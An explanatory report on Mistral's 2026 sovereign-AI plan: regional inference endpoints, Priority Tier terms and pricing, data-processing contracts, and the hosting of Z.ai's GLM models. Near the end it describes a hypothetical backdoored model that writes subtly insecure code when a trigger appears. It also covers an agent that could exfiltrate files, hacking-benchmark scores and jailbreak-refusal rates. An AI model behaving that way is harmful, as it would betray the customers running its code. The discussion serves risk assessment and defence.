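# Mistral's August 2026 plan for sovereign AI in Europe: regional inference, hosted open models and new data centres

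## What Mistral announced on 11 August 2026

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. In June 2025 it announced a business that rents out the computers that run these models. On 11 August 2026 it set out a plan for "sovereign AI" in Europe. Suppliers define that phrase differently, but its core meaning is that a country or an organisation can decide which AI it uses, where that AI runs, and who can stop it or see the data.

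Mistral's post, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, has three parts. Customers can choose whether Mistral processes their requests in Europe or in the United States, and some can pay for a promised level of service. Mistral will also host models that other developers have released for anyone to run, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. Finally, a group of large European companies is using an instrument called the European Compute Unit (ECU) to commit for several years to computing capacity, most of which Mistral has yet to build.

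Mistral ties the parts of the plan together with the claim that computing capacity ("compute") is scarce and hard to secure, and that without assured access to it Europe will not control the AI its industries and institutions come to rely on. It is hard to dispute that access is necessary, because a model is useless without machines to run it, however generous its licence. But the machines need not be Mistral's, since a bank that fills its own server room with the right chips also has assured access. Having plenty of machines also does not necessarily give a continent control over what runs on them. Mistral's case for building the capacity itself rests on scale. It argues that pooled commitments can support infrastructure that no participant could secure alone.

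Mistral had made the political half of this case before. In a policy playbook the company had published by April 2026, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that controlling "our AI and infrastructure is not optional" and that Europe needed to drive demand for homegrown AI. Mistral used the playbook to ask public authorities for fast-track visas, tax credits and EU funds, among other things. The August plan instead gathers demand through contracts, though The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* notes that one of the five companies that signed, Caisse des Dépôts, is a French state financial institution.

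Mistral's post is dated 11 August, though some listings wrongly give a November date. The Next Web also gives 11 August, and on 24 August Mistral wrote that it had introduced the ECUs "in early August". The terms in the post also match those the technology site Techzine reported in August, with a choice of region already on sale and other developers' models to follow soon.

### From models to machines

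Fortune (2025) reported that Mensch, who had worked at Google's DeepMind laboratory, set up Mistral in April 2023, and that two former Meta researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, joined him. In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. In its post about that round, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral said it works with more than 125 large companies, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC.

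Mistral specialises in open-weight models. A language model stores what it learns in training as a very large set of numbers, called weights. Many developers keep the weights private and sell only the model's answers, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes them so that others can download the model and run it under a licence. A recent example is Mistral Large 4. Dotson (2026) reported its release on 29 October in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, and Euronews (2026) reported in *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* that an organisation can run the model on its own computers and servers. Mistral values open weights because they let users see inside a model, adapt it and keep what they build with it.

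Mistral says that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. A customer with its own servers already has a good deal of sovereignty, since Mistral cannot switch off a model running on someone else's machine. *Announcing AI for Citizens*, Mistral's pitch to governments, offers self-hosting "for full control" and data centres operated by Mistral and local partners for easier access to advanced equipment. The August plan mostly concerns the second option. It is for customers who lack chips, or who want more at busy times, and who will accept Mistral as the operator in exchange.

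Mistral at first trained and ran its models on capacity rented from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and later turned to CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, BeBeez reports. On 11 June 2025 it launched Mistral Compute, which rents out computing capacity and related services, from bare servers to a fully managed platform. Mistral (2025) explained that GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI, were expensive and scarce, and the software around them was patchy. The company had therefore built a platform for its own use, which it could now sell. It also gave a political reason, that ownership of AI infrastructure "should not be restricted to two or three powerful companies". The ten launch partners included BNP Paribas, Orange, SNCF and Thales.

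VentureBeat described the launch as a shift from only developing models to controlling the entire technology stack. That overstates Mistral's control, because Nvidia supplies the chips. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* reported an installation of 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in a data centre in Essonne, south of Paris. A year later Lacroix, by then chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that it was a bit too early for Mistral to think about designing its own chip.

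The cloud business is also young. According to Mistral's *The frontier AI cloud*, procurement began in April 2025, the first racks of chips arrived that July, and the equipment was serving production work by February 2026. The first external customers came in March. Mistral had therefore been serving outside customers on Mistral Compute for about five months when it announced commitments that, according to The Next Web, run for around five years.

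### Inference and megawatts

Inference is the use of a trained model. *Regional inference*, Mistral's technical guide to the new service, defines it as the step in which a model processes an input and generates an output. It happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question, and at every step of a coding agent's work. For a company that uses AI without building it, inference is the part that matters day to day. It is also when a customer's letter or secret source code passes through the computer running the model. A regional endpoint is a web address for inference requests that the supplier commits to process in a named region. Mistral makes no commitment about location for requests sent to its ordinary global address.

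Data-centre companies state capacity in units of electric power, because the power supply limits how many chips a building can run. According to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks on a March 2026 loan to Mistral, the loan paid for 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips near Paris and brought Mistral's powered capacity to 44 megawatts (MW). Dividing that capacity by the number of chips gives about 3.2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. The true figure must be lower, because Mistral also runs an earlier generation of chips. At 3.2 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW, would power more than 300,000 GB300 chips.

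### Location, operator and law

A regional endpoint determines where data is processed, with exceptions. It does not determine who is in charge, though sellers of sovereign AI tend to imply that it does. Mistral notes that control-plane data, which includes account details, access keys and billing records, may still be held outside the chosen region. The company also reserves the right to make limited transfers to sub-processors, the other firms that handle customers' data on its behalf.

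Who operates the machines matters separately from where they are, because the operator can shut them down or change the terms of access. An American cloud company that owns a data centre in Frankfurt still runs it, even if all the data stays in Germany. *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the worry in Europe's boardrooms and ministries about whether companies can run advanced AI without ceding control of their data to US-operated infrastructure.

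Legal jurisdiction can depend on who operates a data centre as well as where it is. A government with authority over a company may be able to give it orders about machines abroad, so data stored in Europe can still be within reach of a foreign court. Requests sent to Mistral's American region go to machines on US soil that a French company manages, so the hardware and its operator are tied to different governments.

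The Next Web reads the August announcement as a claim about jurisdiction over where the weights run, not where the model came from, so it can include a Chinese model. The same reading covers Nvidia's chips housed in European buildings under European law. Whether European jurisdiction is enough depends on which kind of dependence a customer fears. A company worried that its data will leak to a foreign government has different needs from one worried that the next shipment of chips will not arrive.

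### Mistral's three tests

Mistral judges sovereignty by three tests: operational control, choice of model and assured capacity. These correspond to the three parts of its announcement, which is unsurprising because Mistral wrote the tests. They are still useful because outsiders can check each one against documents, contracts and buildings.

Operational control means that the customer decides where inference happens and can rely on it to keep working. Mistral offers regional endpoints to let customers choose the location, and a paid service level called Priority Tier to provide reliability. It says that no other European AI laboratory offers both. A customer with its own hardware has operational control without buying either.

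Companies now combine several AI models, say a strong one for long reasoning, a cheap one for bulk work and a third trained on their own records, and the best model for each job keeps changing. If every change of model means a change of supplier, the customer must settle the questions of location and contract again. Mistral therefore promises to host outside models on the same machines as its own, with the same choice of region and the same service guarantees.

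Assured capacity is the hardest test to pass because it concerns the future. The customer has to know that enough machines will exist in several years and that some of them will be available to it. Mistral addresses this with the ECU, which gives customers access to infrastructure that Mistral builds in return for a multi-year commitment. The total of these commitments helps determine what Mistral builds and where.

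None of the tests covers jurisdiction. A supplier could offer a choice of region, a wide range of models and reserved capacity, and still answer to a foreign government. The tests also measure what individual customers get, while the plan's main claim is about Europe. Five companies could be well supplied without that claim being true of Europe as a whole. Mistral's definition of sovereignty has also changed. Its September funding post described sovereignty as control in four dimensions: data that stays within the organisation's boundaries, models that it can control and customise, compute that is "private and predictable", and production systems that it can control and audit. This version covers data and auditing explicitly, but its promise about capacity is weaker, since a predictable supply can still be small.

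### What existed on the day

Of everything in the post, only the regional endpoints were generally available on 11 August, at a surcharge and without some features of the global service. Priority Tier was in public preview, and customers had to arrange access with Mistral first, according to Mistral's *Priority Tier* documentation. Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* describes a model in public preview as near-final and still open to unannounced updates. That policy covers models, not service levels, but if "public preview" means something similar for Priority Tier, Mistral was offering a guarantee for mission-critical work through an unfinished product. The documentation promised 99.5% uptime, but by September the product page, *The frontier AI cloud*, promised 99.9%.

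For the hosting of other developers' models, the post used the future tense. Mistral's platform "will support" them, beginning with GLM-5.2.

Most of the capacity was still only planned. Five companies had signed up for it: the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel-technology firm Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and the shipping group CMA CGM. The Next Web compares their commitments with a first facility of 44 MW, a target of about 200 MW by the end of 2027, and another of up to 1 GW by 2030. The 1 GW target appears only in the short summary above Mistral's post, and the 200 MW target does not appear in the post at all. Linklaters had already mentioned the 200 MW target in March, and VentureBeat had reported the 1 GW target in May. In August, Mistral added a way to sell the capacity in advance and named five buyers. It did not publish how much they had bought, at what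 price, or when it must deliver.

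## Regional Endpoints and Priority Tier: what customers can buy now

The regional endpoints and Priority Tier both work through Mistral's API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The value of both services depends on details in Mistral's developer documentation and contracts.

### One request, step by step

If an insurer in Munich wants a model to summarise a claimant's letter, its software sends the letter to an address that determines the region. Mistral has a global address and two others with "eu" or "us" inserted. In recent versions of Mistral's code library, a developer picks the region with a single setting. If the developer forgets the setting, the request goes to the global address and still works, but with no guarantee of location.

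The request includes a key that identifies the insurer's account. The key, usage analytics and other operational metadata are control-plane data, which Mistral may handle outside Europe. The letter is supposed to stay in the region, but a record of when the insurer sent the request and how long it was may leave. Such a record is harmless for most customers, but a sudden burst of requests from a law firm might hint that it is working on a secret takeover.

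The letter then reaches a model running on GPUs in the region. Mistral says it manages this hardware, which does not necessarily mean that it owns it. The EU endpoint draws on several data centres in the EU and in the countries of EFTA, the trade association of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, so it may process the letter outside the EU. This makes little difference under European data protection law, since three of the four EFTA countries apply the same regulation and the European Commission has ruled that Switzerland's protection is adequate. But it could matter to a public body whose rules specify the EU. Customers also cannot pick a country, only Europe or the United States, so a hospital that must keep patient records in France cannot get that assurance from the regional endpoints.

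Once the model has produced the summary, Mistral returns it with a request identifier. Sub-processors elsewhere may have handled some of the data under Mistral's exception for "limited, safeguarded transfers".

| | Global | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised location | None | EU and EFTA countries | United States |
| Surcharge on list price | None | 10% | 10% |
| Models | Full range | Those hosted in the region | Those hosted in the region |
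| Tools | Full range | Function calling only | Function calling only |
| Agents, Batch and Files | Yes | No | No |

The US endpoint works like the European one and suits American customers with their own location rules. Both can also shorten delays for nearby users. A request to the global address may well run in Europe anyway, perhaps on the same machines, so the extra 10% pays for the commitment to run it there.

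### The features that do not work in a region

Each regional endpoint serves only the models that Mistral hosts in that region. Because model names are the same everywhere, a developer has to request the list from the regional address before relying on that endpoint. Developers are most likely to run into problems with new models. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* announced a public preview of the company's largest model on 6 October, and a customer who had to use the European endpoint would have needed to check its list before planning to use the model.

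The limit on tools is more serious. Function calling is the only tool that works on the regional endpoints. In function calling, the developer describes functions that the customer's own software can run, such as looking up an insurance policy. When a lookup would help, the model outputs the name of the function and the values to use. The insurer's software runs the lookup and sends the result back in a new request.

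Mistral's built-in tools are therefore excluded. Mistral AI's *Pricing* lists web search and code execution at $30 per 1,000 calls, and image generation at $100 per 1,000 images. Function calling is probably allowed because the customer runs the tool and Mistral's machines only have to generate text. A web search has to send a query elsewhere, possibly outside the region. Function calling alone does not keep data in Europe either, since the insurer's own software could pass the claimant's name to a service in California. However, the insurer would be responsible for that and could prevent it.

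Agents, Batch and the Files API are also unavailable on the regional endpoints, which only handle requests that need no stored history. All three require Mistral to keep customer data between requests. Agents can keep a memory from one conversation to the next, Batch queues requests and processes them over 24 hours, and Files stores uploaded documents.

A capable engineering team can work around most of this. It can keep conversations in its own database and resend the relevant part each time, split an overnight batch of contracts into thousands of separate requests, or run an agent on its own servers and use the European endpoint only for the model's steps. These workarounds take effort, and resending old conversations adds to the bill.

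The regional guarantee does not apply to any workload that depends on an unsupported feature, but Mistral does not define "workload". If the insurer's claims assistant makes 1,000 ordinary summaries and one web search, the guarantee could lapse for only the search or for the whole assistant, depending on how strictly the term is read. Mistral also does not promise that every unsupported call will fail with an error. Without an error, engineers are unlikely to notice that the guarantee has lapsed.

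Mistral offers more than this in its marketing. Its cloud product page says that Studio, its developer platform, and Vibe, its assistant, come "with the same regional controls" when they run on Mistral Compute. Customers who negotiate a contract may get more than the public API provides. The documentation is the better guide for anyone buying the public API.

### What a log can prove

A customer can keep a log to show that it used the right region. Mistral recommends recording the address, region setting, model, time and request identifier for every regional request. Many companies send their AI traffic through a gateway, a program that sits between their software and the supplier. They also need the gateway's logs, because the gateway determines which address receives the request.

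Such logs are good at catching mistakes, which are the most likely reason for a request to go to the wrong place. An auditor could use them to confirm that every request in March went to the European endpoint, but not where the model ran, because Mistral's systems assign the work to a machine after the request arrives. Mistral words this carefully, calling the endpoint the source of truth for the "requested" geography.

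Customers would learn little about where a request was processed by timing the replies. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a detour from Paris to Virginia and back, roughly 12,000 kilometres, adds at least 60 milliseconds. That delay would be hard to detect because a large model can easily take several hundred milliseconds to produce its first word. The 10% surcharge on the invoice is slightly better evidence, but it only shows how Mistral classified the request.

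The remaining option is an audit. Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), the part of the contract that governs personal data, entitles customers to request documents that demonstrate compliance. If the documents cannot reasonably satisfy a customer, it may have one on-site audit a year. The customer must give at least 90 days' notice, agree on the auditor with Mistral, pay the whole cost and treat the findings as Mistral's confidential information. A start-up probably couldn't meet these terms, though a large bank could.

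Even the bank would have difficulty, because the audit tests compliance with the addendum, which has no clause on regional endpoints. This version took effect in March 2026, months before Mistral launched the endpoints. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a revision on 27 July, two weeks before the launch, but none of the four sentences changed were about regions.

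It seems reasonable for a customer to argue that choosing the European address is an instruction about how to process its data, which the addendum obliges Mistral to follow. But in the same document, the customer also gives Mistral general permission to transfer personal data to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, and to other countries under standard safeguards. A customer with a legal duty to keep data in Europe would be safer with the region written into its signed order.

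None of this is evidence that Mistral sends requests to the wrong place, and doing so would be foolish for a company selling sovereignty, but customers are still trusting it to send them to the right one.

### Processing and keeping are separate

Where Mistral processes a letter is a separate matter from how long it keeps it. According to ConductAtlas' *Data Retention*, which draws on Mistral's privacy policy, Mistral normally keeps API prompts and answers for 30 days to monitor for abuse, and keeps data from the Agents API until the customer closes the account. Mistral might therefore process the claimant's letter in a few seconds and then store it for a month.

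Zero data retention prevents this. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* explains that once the control is on, Mistral does not store or log the inputs and outputs of supported requests for longer than it needs to generate the answer. It applies to requests that need no stored history, which is also the kind that the regional endpoints accept, so customers can use the two together.

Zero data retention and the European endpoint are not substitutes for each other. With zero data retention on the global address, a machine in Virginia might process the letter, though it would keep nothing. The European endpoint alone keeps processing in the region, but the letter then goes into the 30-day store, whose location is unclear. Mistral's commitment covers inference and "the associated processing", but the company does not specify whether that includes abuse monitoring. The addendum also makes Mistral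 AI a "controller" for monitoring, the legal term for a party that decides for itself why it uses personal data. Zero data retention removes the problem by turning off abuse monitoring for API requests.

Customers must, however, submit a request for it with legitimate reasons, which Mistral AI approves or refuses at its discretion. They can buy the other control from a price list.

According to a software-written summary by ConductAtlas, the commercial terms of 25 September allow Mistral to train on data from its experimental "Labs Models" unless the customer has activated zero data retention. ConductAtlas also says that an August revision had widened that category to include preview models. If Mistral counted the October preview of Mistral Large 4 as a Labs Model, customers who tried it without zero data retention may have contributed to Mistral's training data, whichever region they chose.

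### Sub-processors and a changing map

Mistral has given different locations for its processing over the years. On an older help page, it says its servers are in Sweden. In its data terms, it once listed Google Cloud in Ireland as the location of the personal data it handled. Both could be true, because Mistral rented capacity from more than one cloud company.

On 10 February 2025, Mistral added the United States to the places where it processes personal data on Google Cloud, according to *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* (Schneider, 2025). Schneider is a team member at Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to online services' terms. In the same edit, Mistral narrowed its duty to notify customers. It had previously undertaken to tell them of "any changes" to its list of sub-processors, but now it would do so only when it added or replaced one. Because Google was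 already on the list, Mistral could have sent European data to American machines under the new wording without notifying customers.

Europe was still the usual location for processing, according to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, an entry in a directory of European software. It cites Mistral's help centre for EU processing by default and says customers had to opt into the American endpoint. A directory is a weak source, and the Google change suggests that the default had exceptions. The documentation for the 2026 service is clearer. The ordinary address has no promised location, and a customer that wants processing in Europe pays 10% more.

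Customers are partly paying for something that used to be free, but the new endpoint gives them a slightly firmer assurance. The earlier arrangement mostly described where the servers happened to be, and Mistral was able to extend it to another continent with one edit. The new endpoint comes with a stated commitment, though with exceptions.

How firm this commitment is depends partly on who the sub-processors are, and the addendum names none. Mistral lists them in its online Trust Center, and anyone who wants to be told of additions and removals has to subscribe to email alerts, according to Mistral AI's *Who are your subprocessors, and how can I stay updated on changes?* Schneider's record, from early 2025, identifies one sub-processor, Google Cloud. Mistral had no machines of its own in service then, so Google's part in European inference may since have shrunk or ended. If an American company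 still handles some of the data, it may also have to answer to American authorities.

Customers have limited influence over the list of sub-processors. By signing the addendum, they give Mistral AI advance permission to appoint any sub-processor. They have ten days from notice of a new one to object, in writing and only on grounds of data protection law. If the two sides cannot resolve the objection, Mistral may terminate the agreement or the affected product. An insurer whose claims department depends on the service would therefore hesitate to object. Mistral accepts liability if a sub-processor fails in its data protection duties, which gives the company a reason to choose carefully.

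The gap that Schneider found also seems to remain. Subscribers receive an email about an "addition or replacement". A second clause requires notice of any changes to the list, but ties this to the hiring of a new sub-processor. Customers can object only to a new appointment. If an existing supplier began processing data in another country, that would probably trigger neither notice. The addendum also covers only personal data. A chipmaker's designs or a bank's source code may contain none, in which case the customer has to rely on the confidentiality terms in the main contract.

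In August, VentureBeat's *Mistral AI wants to build 1 gigawatt of European compute by 2030* reported that Mistral plans to offer an endpoint that runs entirely on infrastructure it controls. Mistral's announcement does not include this plan, and its guide lists only the three endpoints, so the report is hard to confirm, and it gives no launch date. Customers most worried about sub-processors can't yet buy this stricter service. The plan also suggests that the current European endpoint does not run wholly on machines Mistral controls, since Mistral would otherwise have little reason to add the new one.

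### Priority Tier is a place in the queue

Ordinary API requests get what Mistral calls best-effort routing, and an answer can take anything from seconds to minutes, even when the request goes to the right region. Priority Tier is meant to keep the wait to seconds. Mistral processes priority requests first when its machines are busy.

To get Priority Tier, a company tells its contact at Mistral which models it plans to use and how much traffic it expects. Mistral then sets limits for each model, usually in requests or tokens per minute. (A token is the unit of text that models process, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) The company's developers then have to mark each request that needs priority. Unmarked requests go into the standard queue, even if the company has paid for Priority Tier.

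A request marked for priority gets it only if the customer has an active entitlement, Mistral has set up the model for the service, the request falls within the agreed limits, and priority capacity is available for that model in that region at that moment. Otherwise, Mistral handles the request as standard traffic. Every response includes a label showing which tier served it, so the customer can count how often this happens.

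Fallback is sensible because a slow answer is usually better than none, and without it a company that went one request over its limit would get an error. But a customer may reach its limit just when it most needs fast answers. If a hailstorm in Bavaria tripled the Munich insurer's claims overnight, its priority allowance would cover only a normal busy day's traffic. Much of the rest would join the standard queue, along with requests from any other customers over their limits. Mistral can raise the limits but warns that it may need advance notice, which the insurer would have little time to give before a storm.

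Priority Tier also runs on shared machines, so a customer that wants machines to itself needs a different product. The tier gives a customer an advantage over others in the queue, which would shrink if most of them had bought it too. The individual limits presumably exist to stop Mistral from selling more priority than it can deliver.

Customers can combine priority with a European endpoint if the model is available in Europe, Mistral has set it up for priority, and there is enough capacity there. If a request to that endpoint loses its priority, it should still stay in Europe, because fallback changes the queue but not the endpoint.

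### How much downtime 99.5% allows

The standard service has no service-level agreement (SLA), so the 99.5% uptime promise in Mistral's documentation applies only to Priority Tier. At 99.5%, the service could be down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month without breaking the promise. Mistral's product page gives 99.9%, which would allow about 43 minutes, so customers need to know which figure is in their contract.

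Customers also need to know how Mistral measures its 99.5% uptime commitment. Mistral's documentation does not give the measurement period. If it is a year, the commitment allows almost 44 hours of downtime, which could all fall in one week. The documentation also does not define uptime, so a priority request that falls back to the standard queue and is answered two minutes later might count as a success, even though the customer paid to avoid that delay. Mistral lists no exclusions, such as planned maintenance.

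The remedy for a breach is just as uncertain. Mistral's product page describes the SLA as "financially backed", which normally means that customers get credit or money back after a month of substandard service. But its general commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them from September, make all payments "non-refundable, non-cancellable, and non-creditable" and provide the products "as is". The SLA can only be financially backed if a separate agreement overrides those terms. Mistral refers to Priority Tier terms for each customer, so such an agreement may well exist. A buyer would need to read it to find out what Mistral would owe after a breach, because the public figures don't include that information.

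The general terms cap each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the insurer had spent $1,750 a month for a year, it could recover at most $21,000, whatever the outage had cost it. ConductAtlas also reports that the terms exclude indirect losses, and that since 25 September customers who object to a material change can no longer stay on the old terms for up to a year. They have to accept the new terms or stop using the service before the change takes effect.

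Mistral's actual performance is harder to judge than its promise. In September 2026, canivibe's *Is Mistral AI down?*, an independent status tracker, showed 91.03% uptime for Mistral over 90 days. That would mean about 194 hours of trouble, when a 99.5% standard would allow 10.8, but the figure should not be taken literally. The tracker was showing a minor outage as degraded service, and the one recent incident it listed was reduced performance in a single model, so the figure may well include hours in which most requests went through. It also has no specific data on Priority Tier, whose customers' requests go ahead of others in the queue. Still, a gap that large is a good reason for buyers to keep their own records of failures.

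### What the two services do to a bill

Mistral AI lists its open-weight model Mistral Large 3 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. A company that sends the model 1.4 billion tokens in a month and gets 200 million back pays $1,000 at standard prices, $700 for input and $300 for output. The same work costs $1,100 through a regional endpoint, if the model is available in the region, because Mistral charges 1.1 times the list price for all tokens. With Priority Tier, it costs $1,750, or 1.75 times the list price.

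Mistral doesn't explain how the two surcharges combine when a customer buys both. For usage that costs $1,000 at list price, the bill would be $1,925 if the multipliers compound (1.1 × 1.75), or $1,850 if Mistral adds each surcharge to the list price separately. The lower figure seems slightly more likely, because Mistral defines each multiplier against "standard list pricing" and not against a price that already includes the other. The difference is only $75 here, but it would be $75,000 a month for a company whose monthly usage costs $1 million at list price.

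The priority price also assumes that every request gets priority. If a fifth of the work fell back to the standard queue, and Mistral charged standard rates for it, the bill would drop from $1,750 to $1,600. Mistral charges the premium whenever it serves a request as priority, even if there is no queue to skip. Developers could therefore save money by leaving requests unmarked at night, when there may be no queue, but those requests would have no uptime promise.

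Caching can save more. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, Mistral can reuse earlier work and charge up to 90% less for the repeated part. It applies the priority multiplier after that discount. If 1 billion of the company's 1.4 billion input tokens qualified for the full 90% discount, the standard bill would fall to $550 and the priority bill to $962.50. The priority bill would then be lower than the standard bill without caching.

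## GLM-5.2: a Chinese open model on Mistral's platform

Until August 2026 Mistral hosted only its own models, according to Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first*. The first outside model, GLM-5.2, comes from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad. Zhipu has plenty of money to develop more models. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reports that about $2 billion of the $5 billion came from a sale of shares.

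### What GLM-5.2 is

Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). The download is 1.51 terabytes and contains 753 billion weights. GLM-5.2 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many separate parts that uses only a few of them for each token. About 40 billion weights are active at a time, so an answer takes much less computation than the total suggests, but the host still needs enough memory for all 753 billion. The model reads only text, so it can't process images such as scanned forms.

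GLM-5.2 can take in up to a million tokens, five times as many as its predecessor. Long inputs require a lot of computation because a language model relates each token to the ones before it. GLM-5.2 reduces this work with an indexer, a component that selects the most relevant earlier tokens. Four layers of the model share one indexer, according to Z.ai's description, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces in *GLM 5.2*. For a million-token input, this sharing cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9.

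GLM-5.2 is mainly for programming and for agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out long tasks. NVIDIA (2026), which also offers the model to developers, lists complex software engineering, mathematical reasoning, command-line automation and ordinary conversation among its uses.

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked GLM-5.2 first among open models and third among all models on its Intelligence Index, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Shen (2026) wrote in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* that no Chinese model had previously reached the global top three on a major benchmark.

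Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software with almost no conditions, so Mistral didn't need separate permission or a contract to host it. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens on its own service, and Mistral charges the same.

### The move to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.2 did not stay on the platform for long. Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) dates the model to 6 August, five days before the company announced that it would support the model. Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three days after the announcement, according to *GLM-5.3*, a catalogue page from Opper, a gateway company that sells access to models through many hosts.

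Mistral made GLM-5.3 generally available on 28 September. Mistral's *Changelog* records that it deprecated GLM-5.2 a day later and set 31 October as that model's last day. Customers had 32 days to move to GLM-5.3, which cost the same. On 22 October Mistral added GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller and much cheaper model that can also read images.

Mistral's guide to regional inference doesn't name any GLM model, but the European endpoint appears to serve GLM-5.3. Opper lists both a European and a global route through Mistral, and prices the European one at $1.54 for input and $4.84 for output, exactly 10% above Mistral's list price. Opper also says that Mistral keeps no data on either route. Opper probably arranged this itself, since Mistral's direct customers have to apply for zero data retention.

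GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a mass of text is trained further on tasks and feedback. In Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rises from 46.2 to 66.9. The gain in hacking ability is proportionally larger. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 completed 39 within six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

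Z.ai wrote that this ability had developed faster than it expected. TechNode (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks of further safety evaluation. Two models with the same base and almost the same name can differ this much, which is awkward for European customers. A bank that had tested GLM-5.2 thoroughly would have to repeat its tests on GLM-5.3, and Mistral gave it about a month to do so.

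### What changes when Mistral runs the weights

An open-weight model runs from a file of weights, with some software and a large enough machine, and doesn't have to contact its developer. If the Munich insurer used Z.ai's own service, the claimant's letter would go to a Chinese company. According to Opper, that service runs in Singapore, holds content flagged by abuse monitoring, and uses sub-processors that may read what customers send. When the insurer uses GLM-5.3 through Mistral, Z.ai receives neither the letter nor any record that it was sent. Mistral still receives both, and the same exceptions for control-plane data and sub-processors apply as for its own models.

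Open weights also stay the same once someone has downloaded them, whereas the developer of a closed model can alter or withdraw it. But a customer of a hosted service benefits from this only while the host keeps the old version running. Mistral kept GLM-5.2 for at most 86 days. Another host, Berget AI, dropped it even sooner, on 18 September, according to Olsson's *Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash are now generally available*. Hosts have a good reason to drop old models, because every extra model ties up scarce chips. A customer that needs a fixed version has to keep its own copy of the weights and find machines to run it, on its own premises or under a private contract.

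The third benefit, that the customer can replace the host, is the most solid. Opper lists twelve companies that serve GLM-5.3 from the EU or the wider European Economic Area, including Scaleway in France, evroc in Sweden and Mistral itself. Deutsche Telekom's IT services company, T-Systems, added the model to its own cloud on 2 November. To switch hosts, a developer mostly needs to change the API address, the API key and the model name.

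These hosts' prices on Opper range from $0.20 for input and $0.64 for output to $1.96 and $5.99, and eight of the eleven other hosts charge less than Mistral for both. Some of the cheapest may be running a compressed version of the model, which needs less memory and can give slightly worse answers. Hugging Face, the site where Z.ai publishes its weights, lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3, so two hosts may run different versions under the same name.

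Having several hosts also helps with outages. Opper calculates that six of the model's hosts averaged 95.67% uptime over 30 days, or about 31 hours of disruption each, while its own gateway had none because it could always switch to a working host. Opper sells that gateway, and it took the figures from the hosts' status pages. Still, a customer with accounts at two hosts is better protected than one relying on a single host's SLA. Mistral's customers can easily move from its GLM service to another host's, and the same is true of Mistral's own open-weight models if other companies choose to host them.

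### What stays with the model

Mistral serves GLM-5.2 "without Mistral modifications", so the customer gets whatever behaviour Z.ai trained into it. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data. A model from a Chinese developer may avoid or slant subjects that are politically sensitive in China. That would be a serious problem in a ministry's public chatbot but a minor one in a tool that fixes software bugs.

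Hidden flaws are a harder problem. In principle, a developer could train a model to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular company's name in a file, and then to write code with a subtle security hole. An attacker who tampered with the training data might do the same without the developer's knowledge. Open weights help less here than Mistral's phrase about seeing inside a model suggests, because nobody can read 753 billion numbers as they would read a program. Ordinary testing would probably miss the flaw unless it happened to include the trigger. This is a reason for caution with any model whose training outsiders can't inspect, but it isn't evidence that GLM contains such a flaw.

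The harm a flaw could cause depends on what the model is allowed to do. If GLM only summarises a letter, it produces text that a clerk can check. But when it works as a coding agent, the customer's software runs the commands it writes, and even with a regional endpoint, one of those commands could send a file to a server anywhere in the world.

The sensible protection is to confine the agent. When Z.ai measured GLM-5.3's hacking skills, it ran the agent in a container, a sealed-off environment on the computer, and let it reach only a short list of websites. Z.ai did this to stop the model from looking up answers, but a bank could use the same set-up to stop its code from leaking. The bank would also need people or separate tools to review the code the agent writes.

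Mistral tested a different kind of safety in October, when it released the weights of its own Mistral Large 4. It took the hacking-related prompts from three public collections of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, and measured how often open models refused them. Mistral reported these averages:

| Model | Developer's country | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|---|
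| Mistral Large 4 | France | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | United States | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 51% |

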